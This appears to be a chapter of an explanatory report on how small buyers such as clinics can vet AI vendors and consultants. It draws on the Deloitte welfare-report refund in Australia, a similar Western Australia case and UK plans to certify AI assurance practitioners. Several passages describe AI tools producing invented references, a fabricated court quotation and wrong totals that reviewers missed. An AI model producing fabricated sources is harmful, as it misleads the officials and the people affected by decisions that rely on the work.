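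The contract should let the clinic leave without penalty if the assistant misses the agreed measures or the vendor switches to a new model that fails the same test. It should also require the vendor to give the clinic regular copies of its bookings in a format that other software can read. Because a vendor can disappear within weeks, as AllHere nearly did, the clinic should keep a phone line that reaches a receptionist.

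## Consultants: a refunded Deloitte report and who may give AI advice

A buyer that cannot test an AI product can pay a consultant for advice, but it may be no better at judging the consultant. Large buyers often rely on a well-known firm, but this approach failed Australia's employment department in 2025. The department had paid the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for a report that contained invented references.

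### What the department bought

The report was about the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that suspends or cuts benefits when unemployed people miss obligations such as appointments. The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the system's code and rules matched the law and government policy. Legal compliance was a sensitive subject because an earlier automated scheme, known as "robo-debt", had unlawfully demanded money from people on benefits.

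Deloitte delivered a summary of its findings in June 2025 and the full 237-page report in July. In the summary, *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte wrote that its work was advisory and did not follow Australia's auditing and assurance standards, so it gave no opinion under them. A reader who saw only the title would probably have expected such an opinion.

### Who found the errors

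Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of it, and its title suggested a subject outside her field, according to the Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

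*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) lists what Deloitte later removed: a dozen references to two works Crawford never wrote, two references to a nonexistent report by a Swedish professor, and a made-up quotation from a robo-debt judgment. Deloitte had misspelled the judge's name and attributed the quotation to two paragraphs that do not exist. Rudge thought the quotation was the most serious error because the government was relying on the report to determine whether it was obeying the law.

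A subtler error, noticeable only to someone who read the source, involved a real article by Terry Carney that Deloitte cited under the wrong title. Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released include a journalist's complaint that Deloitte had used the article to support a point about modular software, when it was actually about conditions on benefits.

Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication, though one of the invented books is cited in the second footnote of the Statement of Assurance. The Department of Finance, which manages the government's panel of approved consultants, also learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

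A modest spot check would probably have been enough to find invented references. If 20 of a report's 150 references are invented, someone who looks up ten at random has a 77% chance of finding at least one of them, and someone who looks up 20 has a 95% chance. The arithmetic needs checking too. The Statement of Assurance reports about 194,670 people with suspended payments in a three-month quarter and gives the monthly average as 48,667, which is the total divided by four. Dividing by three gives 64,890.

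### The AI tools that Deloitte used

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed in advance that Deloitte could analyse the system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool running on the department's own cloud account. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the robo-debt case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

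The letter also claimed that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, wrote to Deloitte that nobody had told the department AI had caused them, and asked the firm to correct the claim. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

The department published a corrected report on 3 October, which added a disclosure of the code-analysis tool to the methodology section. Rudge took this as a confession that AI had done the core analysis, and concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations. But according to Deloitte, the false citations came from the final editing. If that is right, the report disclosed a different tool from the one that produced them.

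### A partial refund and unchanged findings

Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, or 22% of the fee. The department had a strong claim to that money because payment depended on a final report of professional quality. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted Deloitte to refund the whole fee.

Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter and accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). By December the partner responsible was leaving, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and officials said they could seek more money if Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) explains that the government reports to the Senate twice a year on breaches of that code, but only for consultancy contracts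 of A$2 million or more. The welfare report was not included because its contract was worth less than that.

Deloitte stands by its findings and recommendations, and the department says their substance has not changed. The findings about poor documentation and software defects rest largely on the code, internal records and interviews, so false footnotes do not refute them. The legal analysis is less well supported. Deloitte called its recheck an "Independent Review", but its own chief risk officer directed it, which makes it a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms. The recheck was apparently also incomplete, because the department issued further corrections on 3 February 2026 (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

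### New contract terms, and a second refund claim

Federal contract documents now cover AI, and each agency must decide whether a consultant may use it. If it agrees, the consultant may use only approved systems, must check their output and must keep detailed records, according to a Department of Finance notice. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns agencies that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the government also planned to add clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

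A consultant who formatted citations with an unapproved chatbot would clearly breach these terms. But the terms leave the checking to the consultant, and Deloitte's own checks had already failed.

Western Australia, which does its own purchasing, had a similar problem in 2026 even though Deloitte disclosed its use of AI. The state paid A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Deloitte said in the study that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays a Guardian report. The study contained invented references and incorrect totals. In one scenario, costs of A$514 million and A$145 million add up to A$659 million, but the study listed the total as A$399 million. In another, the total was A$311 million too high.

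Outsiders found these errors too; Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths". By late October the state wanted its money back, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026). In November it suspended Deloitte from most state government work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Deloitte called the errors minor and said they did not affect its cost-benefit analysis. That is possible if someone miscopied the totals from a sound model, but a reader of the study could not have known whether this was the case.

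Other large firms have published invented references. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text, found them in publications by EY, KPMG and PwC. In a KPMG study of AI agents, only five of 45 citations led to real sources. GPTZero benefits from such findings, but anyone can check whether a source exists without its detector.

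In July 2026 Australia's Treasury proposed larger fines and closer oversight of consulting and audit firms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia proposes overhaul of consulting sector following scandals*. Most of the scandals behind the proposals involved misuse of confidential information, and the changes would mainly affect large partnerships.

### Consultants who work alone

Australia's governments had some power over Deloitte because the firm has money, a reputation and a place on their supplier lists. A clinic that pays an independent consultant £2,000 for advice on booking assistants has much less power over that consultant. Britain does not license AI consultants, and it is unclear whether any other country does.

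Some consultants have duties from another profession, such as chartered accountants and solicitors, who answer to bodies that can investigate complaints. Anyone in Britain who sells a service as a business must also use reasonable care and skill. But advice is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after buying it, so the clinic may never learn that the advice was bad. If it did, a court case could easily cost more than the fee.

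Codes of conduct can add to these duties. The International Council of Management Consulting Institutes issued one on AI in June 2026, according to *ICMCI launches Code for the responsible use of AI in management consulting* (2026), but a consultant who belongs to no professional body can ignore the code.

Private certificates are another option. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, mentions one for algorithm auditors from BABL AI, Brown's own auditing firm, and others from the professional associations ISACA and IAPP. ISACA's requires a recognised auditing qualification, while anyone can sit the IAPP's exam. Both exams are multiple choice, so a pass shows that a consultant knows the subject but not that they can test a booking assistant on a clinic's calendar.

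Brown reports that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) is developing a code of conduct and a way of recognising training courses. This could help buyers tell a serious course from a superficial one, but it would not stop people outside the scheme from selling audits.

### How many buyers and advisers there are

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 11% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2024, compared with 41% of those with 250 or more. The shares have almost certainly risen since. The figures exclude businesses with fewer than ten employees, such as many clinics, and do not show who advised the businesses that bought AI.

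Figures on the supply side are also rough. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counts 524 companies in the assurance market but elsewhere gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without explaining the difference. It estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people, an average of 24 per company on the first count and 78 on the second, and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. None of these figures separates out the independent consultants who advise small firms on what to buy, or measures how good their advice is.

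### Why the UK started with professional certification

The roadmap considers three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use (such as a bias audit), and accrediting firms. It favours starting with individuals, largely because it judges the market too immature for the other two. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so certifying a process might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. One cybersecurity scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Common requirements for accrediting firms would be hard to write because assurance firms do such different work.

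The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, even for individuals. It planned a consortium that would first write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurance work requires, and identify what information assessors need from clients. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors.

The consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT, launched in June 2026 (BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*). It has a year for the preparatory work, so a certificate before mid-2027 looks unlikely. At the launch, the trade association techUK, which runs the consortium's industry advisory group, said the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026)).

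### Objections to the UK's plan

Brown welcomes much of this work but worries about efforts to reinvent a profession that already exists. Accountants have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for giving opinions on matters other than past financial information. It covers independence, evidence and reporting, and requires the criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor could test the claim that a booking assistant transfers to a person at least 99% of callers who mention chest pain, but not the claim that the assistant is "safe".

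Brown argues that AI lacks good criteria of that kind. The EU requires audits of very large online platforms and modelled its method on ISAE 3000. Auditors handled questions about procedures well but had few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved.

The Deloitte case partly supports Brown. Assurance standards existed, and Deloitte said it had not followed them. But a buyer has to know enough to ask for an engagement under those standards, and a national employment department accepted a "Statement of Assurance" that was not produced under them. A small clinic is even less likely to notice the difference.

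A further difficulty with certifying individuals is that auditing how a company manages AI requires technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills, as well as knowledge of the client's industry. These skills "are not naturally present in one person", according to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales. A team could combine them, but a consultant who works alone would need help.

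For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of assurance, standards or training. The interviewees broadly supported certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some feared it would not make practice consistent enough to improve quality. *Going pro?* recommends separate tracks for different specialisms. A clinic, for example, would find a certificate in healthcare products much more useful than a general one.

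BCS wants to go further than the roadmap and require AI practitioners to register professionally, ideally with chartered status. It has relevant experience, but it also awards chartered status and would gain members from such a rule.

### Licences or voluntary registers

A licensing requirement would stop unlicensed consultants from selling AI advice. A voluntary register would leave the market open and let buyers see who has met a standard. To compare the two, suppose that 60 of 100 consultants are competent, and that 90% of the competent ones and 30% of the others would pass an exam.

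| Group | Competent | Not competent | Share competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consultants | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Passed the exam | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Failed the exam | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| Passed an outdated exam | 54 | 24 | 69% |

If everyone sits the exam, a clinic that checks the register has the same 82% chance of finding a competent consultant as it would under a licence. A licence also protects clinics that do not check, but it would remove 34 of the 100 consultants, including six good ones, and those who remained could charge more. A 2015 White House report on licensing in other occupations found that stricter rules raised prices in 9 of 11 studies and improved quality in only 2 of 12.

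As with product certificates, the fixed cost of a licence would be hardest on consultants with few clients, such as those who advise part-time. Small clinics may well depend on such consultants.

The last row of the table assumes that incompetent consultants learn to pass an outdated exam, so that 60% of them get through. Questions about particular models could be out of date within months, but those about sampling, conflicts of interest and how to test a finished product would last much longer. Separate tracks would also let examiners update one subject without rewriting the rest.

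No exam would have prevented Deloitte's errors, though. Everyone on the team had been trained to use AI responsibly, including checking its output against sources. A register would therefore need to do more than test knowledge. It could inspect samples of its members' work, hear complaints from clients, publish its decisions and make members disclose commissions from vendors. Britain went further with financial advisers and banned commission on new retail investment advice from the end of 2012.

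A voluntary register with these powers is the better first step for general advice. A licence is easier to justify when a consultant signs an opinion that other people rely on, because a patient, for example, cannot choose who checks the clinic's software. American states already reserve SOC 2 opinions for licensed accountants, though the allegations against Delve suggest that licensing works only as well as it is enforced. Virginia has ordered a study, due on 1 November 2026, of a possible framework for organisations that independently verify AI systems.

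For now, the clinic has to vet its own consultant. It can ask whether any vendor pays the consultant, speak to two past clients whose products have been running for at least a year, and require the consultant to say which AI tools they used to prepare the advice. It can also hold back a fifth of the fee until someone at the clinic has looked up ten of the references and redone the calculations.
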